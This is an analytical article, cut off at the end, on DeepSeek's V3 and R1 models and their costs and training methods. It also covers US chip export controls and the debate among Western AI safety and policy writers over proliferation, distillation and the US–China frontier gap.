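# The debate among Western AI safety writers over DeepSeek and the US–China race

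## DeepSeek's models and the chip rules they met

DeepSeek is an AI company based in Hangzhou, China. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1, and let anyone download it for free. A week later the American chip designer Nvidia had the largest one-day loss of market value in US stock market history. Western writers on AI safety and policy have argued ever since about what to conclude, and much of the argument is about US export controls, the rules that since October 2022 have limited sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Some writers worried more about proliferation, the spread of a capability to so many actors that no one can withdraw it. Others worried about racing, in which competitors cut safety work or move faster than they otherwise would because they fear a rival will overtake them.

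### Liang Wenfeng and High-Flyer

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder and chief executive, co-founded High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades by algorithm, in 2015. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that by mid-2022 the fund had more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100s, then the most advanced AI chips in the world, and that only four other Chinese companies had as many. High-Flyer announced a large-model project in April 2023, then founded DeepSeek that year and funded it. DeepSeek's stated goal was artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual work a person can, and it promised to publish its models along the way. In a July 2024 interview, translated in *Deepseek* by the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, Liang said he expected AGI within his lifetime and ruled out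 a switch to closed models. He called mathematics and code "natural AGI testing grounds" because a machine can check the answers, which allows a model to teach itself. DeepSeek used this approach to develop its R1 model.

### V3 and R1

DeepSeek (2024) announced V3, a conventional large language model, on 26 December. V3 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, but its "mixture of experts" design uses only 37 billion of them for any one token (a word or piece of a word). Training and running it therefore takes less compute (processing power, which comes mostly from specialised chips). On standard tests, V3 came close to OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

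R1 is a reasoning model, trained largely by reinforcement learning to work through a problem in steps before answering. The text of those steps is its chain of thought. OpenAI had introduced this approach to the public on 12 September 2024 with an early version of o1. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) described the method only in general terms, while DeepSeek published a recipe for training R1.

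Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started from V3-Base, the version of V3 that had not yet learned to act as an assistant. Their first experiment, R1-Zero, used reinforcement learning alone. For each problem the model wrote 16 attempts, and a program scored them by checking the final answer, or by running the code against test cases, with a further reward for keeping to the required format. The training algorithm then compared each attempt's reward $r_i$ with the rest of its group:

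$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Training made attempts with a positive $A_i$ more likely and the others less likely. Suppose four of the 16 attempts are right and earn 1, while the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt gets an $A_i$ of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. DeepSeek provided no examples of good reasoning during this training, but the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its chains of thought grew longer.

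R1-Zero's output was also hard to read and mixed Chinese with English. To make R1, DeepSeek first trained V3-Base on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning. It then ran reinforcement learning with an added reward for staying in one language, and did a second round of training on about 800,000 worked samples. A final round of reinforcement learning also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

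R1 was about level with o1 on mathematics and contest programming, scoring 79.8% against o1's 79.2% on the AIME and earning a rating of 2,029 against 2,061 on the programming site Codeforces. It trailed by 71.5% to 75.7% on graduate-level science questions, and badly, by 30.1% to 47.0%, on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because it had trouble reaching that model from mainland China. DeepSeek (2025) called R1's performance "on par with OpenAI-o1", which was fair for the tasks that DeepSeek had trained for and generous elsewhere. A few commentators dismissed the results as Chinese propaganda in the first week, but researchers at American universities soon reproduced some of them, as CSIS noted.

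DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell it. The company calls R1 open source, but "open-weight model" is more exact because DeepSeek did not publish its training data. The term covers any model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, whether or not the developer publishes the training data and code. Alongside R1, DeepSeek released six smaller models made by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one so that it acquires some of the stronger model's abilities. DeepSeek also ran R1 for paying customers, charging $2.19 per million tokens of output. According to VentureBeat's comparison, OpenAI charged $60 for the same amount from o1, about 27 times as much.

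DeepSeek released R1 a little over four months after the o1 preview. It had released a trial version in November 2024, which *Reasoning Revealed* judged comparable to the o1 preview on several mathematics and problem-solving tests. These intervals are one way to estimate the frontier gap, the number of months by which the best Chinese models trail the best US models. They are a rough guide, because a release date shows when a company chose to publish a model, not when it first had the capability.

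### The $5.576 million

The training cost estimate that made DeepSeek famous comes from a table near the front of the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). DeepSeek trained V3 on a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, and the table multiplies the total chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip per hour.

| Stage of V3's training | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
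| Extension to longer documents | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The total of 2.788 million chip-hours is plausible. Spread over 2,048 chips, it comes to about 57 days, which fits the "less than two months" that DeepSeek gives for pre-training, by far the longest stage.

The $5.576 million total covers only one successful training run. The report says it excludes earlier research and trial experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. It also omits salaries and the price of the cluster, since the calculation assumes DeepSeek rented its chips by the hour. The firm actually spent far more. High-Flyer had spent roughly $180 million on two data centres by mid-2022, and the consultancy SemiAnalysis, relying on anonymous industry sources, put the fund's and DeepSeek's total spending on AI servers at $1.63 billion.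 Nobody outside the company can confirm that estimate, but it would have to be nearly 300 times too high for $5.576 million to describe what DeepSeek had invested. The machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert, whom CSIS quotes with approval, called the cost of a final run "a very unhelpful way to estimate actual cost", though he considered it useful for judging how efficiently a company trains.

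The figure also covers V3, not R1. A later revision of the R1 paper gives the extra cost of turning V3-Base into R1 as 147,000 H800 hours, or $294,000, counted the same way and again excluding preparatory experiments. Much of the press conflated the two models. McKenna (2025), in *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap*, compared "under $6 million" for DeepSeek's new model with what o1 had reportedly cost OpenAI to develop, and put DeepSeek's cost at 3% to 5% of OpenAI's. That compares the computing cost of one company's final training run with another's development budget. Comparing the same type of cost for both companies would still have favoured DeepSeek, but probably by much less.

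### Chips, and the rules on selling them

People worried about AI safety had their own reasons to follow chip policy. Developing AI takes algorithms, data and compute. Algorithms leak and data is easy to copy, but compute consists of physical chips, which governments can count, trace or refuse to sell. Advanced chips also have a very narrow supply chain: Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan makes them, and TSMC depends on machines from the Dutch firm ASML. Compute governance means steering AI development by controlling or monitoring who has access to large amounts of compute. Its advocates hoped it would help regulators identify who was preparing the largest training runs and give rival governments something to inspect if they ever agreed on limits. This approach assumes that the most dangerous capabilities require a great many chips. That assumption made V3 hard for safety writers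 to ignore, because DeepSeek had trained it on 2,048 chips that Nvidia had deliberately weakened.

According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the US government's stated purpose in restricting the chips needed to train frontier models was to limit China's ability to develop weapons with large AI systems. Safety writers who supported the controls had a different purpose from the officials who designed them.

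The first rules, of 7 October 2022, blocked a chip only if it exceeded thresholds for both processing power and interconnect speed, the rate at which chips exchange data. Interconnect speed matters because a large training run spreads over thousands of chips. The A100 and its successor, the H100, exceeded both thresholds. Officials assumed that Chinese buyers would have to fall back on the V100, a chip from 2017, and that Nvidia would need years to design a new chip for the Chinese market.

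Nvidia builds electrical fuses into its chips so that it can switch off defective parts after manufacture. It blew some of these fuses on finished A100s, which cut their interconnect speed to below the export limit without reducing their processing power, and sold the result as the A800. The H800, a version of the H100 with the same kind of restriction, needed some minor re-engineering. Both were legal to export, and good enough that Chinese companies had little reason to smuggle the originals. Former officials told CSIS that the US government had understood the problem by December 2022, but it did not close the loophole until 17 October 2023.

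The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) announced the new rule, which dropped the interconnect test. High processing power alone was now enough to trigger a licence requirement, and the Bureau added a limit on performance density (processing power per square millimetre of chip) to prevent further workarounds. A data-centre chip needs a full licence for China if its total performance score reaches 4,800, or 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92. The government refuses most applications for these licences. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has far less processing power than the H800 but fast memory, so it suits running models better than training them.

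| Nvidia chip | Place in the rules | Legal to sell to China? |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | Over both limits of October 2022 | Never |
| H800 | H100 with slower interconnect | Until October 2023 |
| H20 | Under the limits of October 2023 | Yes, as of January 2025 |

DeepSeek could therefore buy H800s openly for much of 2023, and the later rule stopped new sales without touching chips already in China. Two more packages followed before R1 appeared. In December 2024 the government restricted the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips depend on, along with more chipmaking equipment, and in January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule to cap chip exports to most of the world. (Washington later halted H20 sales and then allowed them again, as Geopolitechs' *China’s Mixed Reactions to the H20 Ban Lift* recounts.)

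It is less certain whether DeepSeek used only legal chips. Much of V3's engineering works around slow links between chips, which would make little sense for a company with plenty of H100s. The analyst Ben Thompson took this as strong evidence that DeepSeek had trained on H800s, but it doesn't show what other chips the company owned. SemiAnalysis claimed to have evidence that the fund and DeepSeek together had at least 10,000 H100s, which a Chinese company would have good reason not to disclose.

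Asked about fundraising in the July 2024 interview that ChinaTalk translated, Liang answered that money "has never been the problem for us" and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He also estimated that the best Chinese developers needed four times the computing power for the same result, twice as much because of weaker model design and training, and twice as much again because of less efficient use of data. His claim about chips fits DeepSeek's efforts to economise on them, but his claim about money deserves some doubt. Kevin Xu, a technology investor interviewed for ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek*, recalled that Liang had once sought venture capital and found no investors. The Information reported that in 2026 the company closed its first outside funding round, raising more than 50 billion yuan.

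### The week of 27 January 2025

DeepSeek published V3's cost figure on 26 December 2024 and released R1 on 20 January 2025, the day of Donald Trump's inauguration. Both were poor dates for attracting Western press coverage, and markets did not react until Monday 27 January, after DeepSeek's chatbot had passed ChatGPT as the most-downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store. Nvidia's shares fell just under 17% that day, erasing $593 billion of its value, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss* (Carew, Cooper and Banerjee, 2025). The Nasdaq index lost 3.1%. Power companies fell too (Vistra by 28%), because investors had been counting on data centres to buy their electricity. Investors reasoned that if good models were this cheap to train, the industry would need fewer chips and less of the infrastructure that supports them.

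The day before, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had called R1 AI's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite whose launch in 1957 shocked the United States into the space race. Trump called it a "wakeup call". Nvidia's shares recovered most of the loss within weeks, but people kept using the Sputnik comparison, which led them to see the release as a contest between two countries before most had read either paper.

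### The commentators

Six people recur in the debate that followed, and several of them had something at stake.

- Dario Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which sells closed models in competition with DeepSeek's and stands to gain if chip controls slow Chinese rivals. He argued that falling costs were nothing new.
- Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and formerly policy director at OpenAI, writes the newsletter Import AI. He had noticed DeepSeek early, and said of the team behind V3's predecessor that the company had hired "inscrutable wizards". (Liang replied that they were mostly fresh graduates.)
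- Miles Brundage worked on policy at OpenAI until October 2024 and had written on compute governance. By the time of R1 he was independent.
- Zvi Mowshowitz writes a long and widely read newsletter on AI, belongs to no laboratory, and thinks that advanced AI could well kill everyone.
- Yann LeCun was then chief AI scientist at Meta, whose Llama models were the best-known American open-weight family. He had long defended open publication and dismissed talk of extinction.
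- Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning at the Université de Montréal, chairs the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment with the backing of some 30 governments. Its first full edition appeared on 29 January 2025, two days after the crash.

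## Whether DeepSeek showed that chip export controls fail

In *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), published by the Washington think tank Brookings two days after Nvidia's crash, John Villasenor argued that the controls might be speeding up Chinese AI. In his view, American companies had so much computing power that they felt little pressure to use it efficiently. DeepSeek's engineers could not get as many of the best chips, so they worked out how to train a strong model with fewer. Villasenor expected other Chinese companies to do the same. He also thought that China would inevitably learn to make leading-edge chips, and would then have both plentiful hardware and the efficient methods it had developed while chips were scarce.

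Villasenor's other objections to export controls predated DeepSeek. He argued that a black market supplied banned chips, that Chinese companies could use chips in foreign data centres without importing them, and that American firms lost sales. He wanted the United States to outpace China through investment and light regulation, and to stop trying to slow it down.

A shortage of chips may well have made DeepSeek more efficient. But the controls backfired only if that gain outweighed what DeepSeek lost by having fewer chips. Villasenor didn't estimate that loss, which most of the replies focused on.

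### Imperfect or counterproductive

When Miles Brundage spoke to ChinaTalk within days of R1's release, he was already annoyed by an op-ed that had declared the controls irrelevant. He accepted that they had side effects and had made DeepSeek's efficiency more likely, but he objected that critics treated an imperfect policy as a counterproductive one. If fewer chips were an advantage, he asked, why not take away the American companies' chips too? "Nobody wants fewer chips," he said, arguing that DeepSeek would gladly accept another 100,000 H100s and run its efficient methods on them.

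Brundage also thought people were reading too much into R1's timing. He compared the first reasoning models to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, because in both cases a simple new idea had started to work and nobody had yet scaled it up. Many companies can afford to compete at that stage. OpenAI had moved quickly from o1 to o3, and he doubted that DeepSeek had enough chips to move as fast.

Distillation is a harder problem for defenders of the controls, because a company that can copy a stronger model needs less compute to train its own. Brundage responded with an extreme case in which both countries have the best possible reasoning model, already shrunk as far as it will go. Each would still want to use it for medicine, cyber security and homework at the same time, and to generate hundreds or thousands of attempts at a hard problem before picking the best. Every copy needs chips, so the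 country with more chips would get more out of the same model. This is a good argument about national power, but it is much weaker for someone whose main fear is misuse, which may take only a single copy.

Although he was sceptical of the controls, Dean Ball came to a similar conclusion in *What DeepSeek r1 Means* (2025). He thought they were always unlikely to keep a Chinese company from reaching a particular benchmark score, because reinforcement learning for reasoning is an algorithm and no export rule can stop talented researchers from discovering one. But he thought the controls could deny China the computing capacity to serve models to millions of people, which he expected to be the source of the economic and military benefits. Zvi Mowshowitz endorsed Ball's reading that week. He believed DeepSeek's figure for its final training run, but also that the company was short of compute.

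Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim disputed the scarcity argument in RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025). If having less compute produced better innovation, they wrote, startups with little of it would lead the field. That counters the claim that scarcity helps in general, but Villasenor could reply that scarcity helps a company with 10,000 chips and an excellent staff. Their stronger point is that researchers discover efficient methods by running experiments, most of which fail, and a company with fewer chips can run fewer of them.

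### Amodei's cost curve

Amodei gave the most quantitative defence of the controls in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, which starts from three observations about how AI develops.

- Spending more on training gives smoothly better results. In his illustration, a $1 million model might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%.
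- New ideas and better hardware keep lowering the cost of any given level of ability, by his guess about fourfold a year. Companies respond by training better models for the same money or more, because better models are worth so much.
- Occasionally a new kind of training appears. Reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new that raising the spend from $0.1 million to $1 million brought huge gains, so several companies could be roughly level for a while.

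He then asked how cheap V3 ought to have been. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the Anthropic model he used for comparison, had cost "a few $10M's" to train. A year of ordinary progress would make an equally good model about four times cheaper. V3 was worse than Sonnet, and Amodei counted that as another factor of two:

$$\text{expected cost of V3} \approx \frac{\text{cost of Sonnet}}{4 \times 2} = \frac{\text{cost of Sonnet}}{8}$$

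If Sonnet cost $40 million, V3 should have cost about $5 million, close to the $5.576 million that DeepSeek published. Amodei concluded that V3 was on trend at best, but that it was new for a Chinese company to be first to demonstrate the expected saving.

The fourfold rate is a guess, but other figures support it. RAND reports that algorithmic progress has halved the compute needed for a given result about every eight months, while hardware performance per dollar doubles every two years. Combined, these rates give a fourfold improvement each year (2^1.5 × 2^0.5 = 4).

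The time interval is less certain. Amodei described V3 as close to American models 7 to 10 months older, and over that period a fourfold annual fall in cost amounts to a factor of only 2.2 to 3.2. With the factor of two for quality, V3 should have been about 4.5 to 6.3 times cheaper than Sonnet. Amodei would not give Sonnet's exact cost. If it was $30 million, V3 was 5.4 times cheaper, which is on trend. If it was $50 million, V3 was nine times cheaper, which is somewhat ahead. In both cases V3 was probably within about a factor of two of the trend, a much smaller advance than implied by the popular claim that DeepSeek had done for $6 million what cost American companies billions.

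Amodei defended the controls by arguing that DeepSeek's success showed little about whether China could obtain enough chips for much more powerful AI. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027, and to require millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. He thought China's ability to get those chips would decide whether only the United States and its allies had such systems. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, a mix of H100s, H800s and H20s worth about $1 billion. He argued that a country could hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion, let alone $100 billion.

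Amodei's argument may be right, but it makes the controls hard to judge. If he is right, no Chinese success with tens of thousands of chips counts as evidence against them, so they can't be properly tested until someone builds at the larger scale.

### Whether scarcity made DeepSeek efficient

Brundage and Amodei both wanted to keep the controls, but they disagreed about how much the controls had driven DeepSeek's innovations. Brundage said that the company had found efficient techniques out of necessity, perhaps sooner than American companies would have. Amodei wrote that DeepSeek was not substantially more constrained than its American rivals and that the controls were "not the main factor" behind its innovations.

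The export controls seem to have prompted some of DeepSeek's techniques more than others. V3 used workarounds for the H800's slow links between chips, which were slow only because of the 2022 rules. But Amodei particularly praised DeepSeek's handling of the key-value cache, the memory in which a model stores its working on the text so far. In an interview translated by ChinaTalk, Liang said this work began when a young researcher who had been studying how attention mechanisms (the part of a model that relates words to one another) had evolved thought of designing an alternative. A team then spent months making it work, and the new design cut memory use to between 5% and 13% of the usual amount. Liang also gave limited resources as a reason to study new architectures, so scarcity may have played some part here too.

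Brundage concedes Villasenor's premise, so he has to show that DeepSeek lost more from the controls than it gained. Amodei does not concede it, but if DeepSeek was hardly short of chips in January 2025, then more than two years of controls had barely affected China's most impressive laboratory. He expected the controls to matter far more for the next generation of chips.

### Anthropic's measurements

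Anthropic ran its own tests of DeepSeek's original R1 and R1-0528, an update from late May, and Jack Clark reported the results to a House committee in June 2025. According to *Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark, 2025), both models were about six months behind the US frontier when they came out. One test asked each model to write code that would speed up the training of another AI model.

| Who wrote the code | Released | Median speed-up |
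|---|---|---|
| R1 | January 2025 | 0.4% |
| R1-0528 | May 2025 | 8.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.6 | October 2024 | 26.25% |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 200% |
| Experienced human engineer | n/a | 400% |

R1 did far worse here than you would expect from its mathematics scores. It also did far worse than those scores would lead you to expect on a set of evaluations about designing and acquiring pandemic pathogens, where R1-0528 scored about 22 out of 100 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored more than 80.

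In *Questions for the Record*, his written answers from that September, Clark (2025) said that R1 had "temporarily narrowed" the American lead from 18 months to six. He did not explain how Anthropic had arrived at 18. Anthropic had a commercial interest and was lobbying for tighter controls, and it compared R1 mainly with its own products on tests that outsiders cannot rerun. Clark did report that R1 beat the latest Claude models on the hardest questions in one evaluation about biological weapons, an unflattering result that makes the rest somewhat easier to believe. Elsewhere he put DeepSeek "six to eight months behind". Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also a competitor, called the Western response to DeepSeek a "massive overreaction".

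Clark misdescribed a source when he told Congress that Liang had "admitted that the company operates at a 4x compute disadvantage" earlier in 2025. The interview he linked to is the one from July 2024, and Liang's factor of four there measured how efficiently Chinese developers trained their models, not how many chips DeepSeek owned. Export controls on chips would not preserve that gap in know-how. Liang's complaint about chip bans in the same interview was better evidence for Clark's case.

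### Chips sold, smuggled and rented

Clark also cited press reports that DeepSeek had delayed R1's successor after failing to train it on chips from Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. If the reports are accurate, they are good evidence that the controls were working, because a company with enough Nvidia chips would have had little reason to try Huawei's. He further inferred that DeepSeek had released no major model since R1 because it lacked compute, but this inference is weaker because companies delay releases for many reasons.

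ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered $16 billion worth of H20 chips in the first quarter of 2025, according to Clark, who opposed the sales because the H20 runs models about 20% faster than the banned H100. The orders support Villasenor's point that the controls cost American firms a lot of money. They also support Brundage, since three of China's richest technology companies evidently wanted more chips than they had.

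Brundage had worried that Nvidia would use DeepSeek's story to get the rules relaxed. Mowshowitz was confident that Trump would not respond to an impressive Chinese model by letting China buy more chips. The administration allowed H20 sales to resume and later approved some sales of the H200, a considerably more powerful chip. Brundage's forecast was therefore the better one, although the sales don't show that DeepSeek's story changed the administration's mind, which was his specific fear.

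The loopholes Villasenor described were also real. Clark described a $390 million Singapore-based scheme to transfer servers to DeepSeek, an amount well within what Amodei thought smugglers could hide. According to *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026), US authorities began investigating another Singapore company, the data-centre operator Megaspeed, in 2024 as part of a wider inquiry into the diversion of Nvidia chips to China.

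Renting computing power abroad may have mattered more than smuggling chips. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated in October 2026 that overseas data centres could supply about a third of China's AI compute by the end of 2027. On 16 November the Bureau of Industry and Security moved to restrict this renting. According to *US moves to block China's remote access to AI chips* (2026), exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, and the rule also covers data centres that provide large amounts of computing to Chinese companies.

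The change came a week after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials reportedly suspected of spying for China. Beijing has rejected the claims. Nvidia then stopped shipping the H200 to China, although the government had approved some sales. At the end of November, the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett promised tighter controls if officials confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China, according to *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026).

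ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026) reports that Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors the November rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably delay the company's next models. His view, coming from a Chinese buyer, is close to what Brundage had argued. Villasenor's prediction about Chinese chips has so far come only partly true. Alibaba announced a chip in September that its chief executive called the most powerful in China, but James Chai, a researcher in Singapore, told the same reporter that Chinese AI companies still depend heavily on Nvidia's best chips.

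### The frontier gap since R1

DeepSeek's V4 Pro appeared in the spring of 2026. CAISI (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models for the US Commerce Department, called it the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated and put it about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI adapted a method from school testing that treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. The probability that model *i* solves task *j* is

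$$p_{ij} = \sigma(\theta_i - \delta_j)$$

where θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ is a function that turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1. CAISI fitted these values to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, and could then see how long ago an American model had been as able as V4. The closest match was GPT-5, from eight months earlier. On CAISI's scale V4 scored 800 and the best American model tested, GPT-5.5, scored 1,260. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times better.

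DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of only two months, shorter than CAISI's estimate. Much of the difference comes from the choice of tests. On a public mathematics contest, V4 scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%, but on an unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI belongs to the department that administers the export controls, so it may have an interest in the result, but it chose its benchmarks in advance, and the research group Epoch AI independently got a similar figure.

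| Estimate by | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Clark | Chinese and US developers before R1 | 18 months |
| Clark | R1 and R1-0528 with the US frontier, 2025 | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI | Chinese models with the US frontier, since 2023 | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| CAISI | V4 Pro with the US frontier, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models with the best closed ones, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |

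These numbers don't form a single trend, because each comes from a different method or compares different things. Clark's 18 months is outside Epoch's range, so some of the narrowing that Anthropic reported may come from how Anthropic measured it. The gap also depends on the skill being tested. In July 2026, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a public ranking for front-end coding, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). But it trailed the leading American models by a wide margin when CAISI and its British counterpart tested it on writing software exploits, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

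The difference in compute is much larger than a lag of a few months might suggest. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers Minimax and Zhipu combined. Critics of the controls can ask why such a large advantage produces such a short lead, and defenders can answer that there would be no lead without it. The spending figures don't settle the question, partly because they also reflect how much money each company had.

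### Slow controls or useless ones

Lin and Heim wrote that export controls need time to work, and Ball thought the gap between American and Chinese models could widen as Nvidia's next-generation Blackwell chips reached American data centres. There was little sign of widening by the spring of 2026, when CAISI estimated the gap at eight months, close to Epoch's long-run average. But China had been buying Nvidia's H20 chips and renting chips abroad, so this was a poor test of strict controls.

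The November 2026 rule allows a better test of the controls. If a lack of compute is what holds Chinese companies back, those that relied on foreign data centres should lose ground to those with their own chips at home. Comparing Chinese companies with one another would remove some of the other differences between China and the US, such as talent and access to capital. If the companies that lost their rented chips keep pace anyway, the case for the controls gets much weaker. It would also get much weaker if a Chinese company trained a model level with the American frontier entirely on Chinese chips, which DeepSeek reportedly tried and failed to do in 2025.

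Brundage and Ball expected the controls to limit how widely China could use AI, so they think the gap between the best Chinese and American models is only part of what matters. A Chinese company could match the frontier on every benchmark and still lack the computing power to serve all its customers. Testing their view would require measuring how much computing power Chinese companies have for running models, and whether they ration it or charge more.

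A wider gap in 2027 would not by itself show whether export controls work, because American companies are also trying to stop distillation. Ahmed (2026) writes in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could lag by up to nine months, and lists both export controls and the distillation crackdown among the causes. That is one month more than CAISI measured before the new rule, and less than the largest gap Epoch has recorded since 2023.

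## Whether the winner was China or open models

In January 2025 Yann LeCun rejected the assumption behind the argument over chips, that the contest is between Chinese and American models. People who took DeepSeek's results to mean that China was passing the United States were "reading this wrong", he wrote in a post that Kellogg quoted in full in *what’s this?*. LeCun argued that open-source models were surpassing proprietary ones. DeepSeek had benefited from open research and free software, including Meta's Llama models and PyTorch, a library for building neural networks that also came from Meta. It had added its own ideas and published the results, so everyone else could now benefit from its work. LeCun also called the fall in technology shares a "major misunderstanding", according to Capacity Media's *Meta’s AI chief*.

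LeCun later warned in a speech at Davos that restricting access to models and data could slow AI progress in the West, and said that the best open models now came from China, according to AI-RADAR's *LeCun and the Rise of Chinese Open Source Models*. The reasoning is that a company that publishes its work gets improvements from outsiders instead of relying only on its own staff.

### Matching is not surpassing

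"Surpassing" was too strong. R1 was about level with o1 on mathematics and programming, and behind it elsewhere. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, puts R1 130 days behind the closed frontier at launch, exactly the time since the o1 preview. By that measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had been only 71 days behind in July 2024. This is a problem for LeCun's view, because if an American open-weight model had come closer to the frontier six months earlier, much of what was new about R1 was that a Chinese company had made it. But another analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, used 17 benchmarks and found the gap at its smallest around R1's release, so the answer depends on how the gap is measured.

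The term "open source" was also generous, since DeepSeek did not release its training data. This is normal. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the standard definition of open source requires. The missing data does little to weaken LeCun's main point, because other developers can build on the weights and the published method without it. His remark about Llama needs more qualification. R1 is not a modified Llama, since DeepSeek trained its base model itself, although some of the smaller models released alongside it are.

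Meta makes Llama, so it had an obvious interest in this story. But LeCun probably believes it. He has kept making the same argument since he left the company, and French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports that talk of restricting publications at Meta helped drive him out.

### What 800,000 samples can do

Jack Clark also thought the open release was what mattered, but it alarmed him. Clark, in *Import AI 397*, wrote that R1 meant the proliferation of AI was now guaranteed. He based this on a result in DeepSeek's paper that he considered underhyped, and the method behind it is simple:

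1. A strong reasoning model answers a great many questions and writes out its chain of thought each time. DeepSeek put together about 800,000 samples with R1.
2. A developer takes an ordinary model, such as Llama-70B, and trains it to reproduce those samples. This step needs no reinforcement learning.
3. The ordinary model starts to reason in the same way. DeepSeek's versions of Llama-70B and Qwen-32B came close to o1-mini, OpenAI's smaller reasoning model, on Codeforces. The distilled models also beat o1-mini on a set of mathematics problems.

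(Clark's headline has 800,000 "tokens", but he means samples, and one chain of thought can run to thousands of tokens.)

The chains of thought matter because they show the ordinary model how to check a step, notice a mistake and go back. OpenAI had hidden o1's chains of thought, which made copying harder. Clark concluded that controlling AI required controlling the platforms that serve reasoning models as well as the chips, to keep the valuable samples from leaking. But once R1's weights were public, anyone with the hardware could generate the samples privately, and he judged that all these forms of control had become "moot". Early evidence supported him. Within about a week of R1's release, Teknium, who develops the open Hermes models, reported that training on just 5,000 R1 samples had given Hermes a reasoning mode.

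This doesn't show that chips had stopped mattering. Clark himself said the method is easy "if you have a good model to start with", and training that model takes a lot of compute. The copies also performed more like o1-mini than like o1. After January 2025, nobody could withdraw access to reasoning at roughly R1's level, but a better reasoning model stays scarce until its developer publishes it or somebody copies it.

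### Clark's case in Congress

In June Clark told a House committee that AI was "a proliferation problem as much as a great power competition problem". He asked for stronger chip controls and for export restrictions on "certain model weights". That request seems hard to reconcile with the view in January that controls were moot.

The two positions fit together better than they seem to. The company that released a strong reasoning model openly was Chinese, so limiting its chips would also limit how good its next open model could be. Clark presented chip controls to the committee as a way to control proliferation. The restriction on weights fits less well. American rules can't stop DeepSeek from publishing, and an American company that publishes its weights exports them everywhere at once. Without an exemption, such a rule would ban open release of the models it covered, and Clark didn't say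 which models he meant. When Representative Haley Stevens asked him about licensing open models, Clark called instead for the government to be able to test all frontier models, open or proprietary. On neither occasion did he propose anything about the leak of samples that had worried him in January.

American laboratories have since raised that problem in complaints about distillation. OpenAI told the Financial Times in January 2025 that it had seen some evidence of DeepSeek training on its models' outputs. Constantin (2026) reports in The Next Web that by July 2026 Amodei wanted a crackdown on the practice. Outsiders can rarely check such accusations, because only the company serving a model can see who queries it and how much. DeepSeek probably didn't copy R1's reasoning directly from o1, because it couldn't see o1's chains of thought, but it could have used ordinary answers from OpenAI's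 models.

The dispute also bears on LeCun's claim. If open models gain much of their ability from training on the outputs of closed ones, they will tend to trail the closed models rather than overtake them. Brundage expected the leading companies to adapt, and mentioned a rumour that Anthropic was holding back a large model to distil it privately before anyone else did.

### How much to give away

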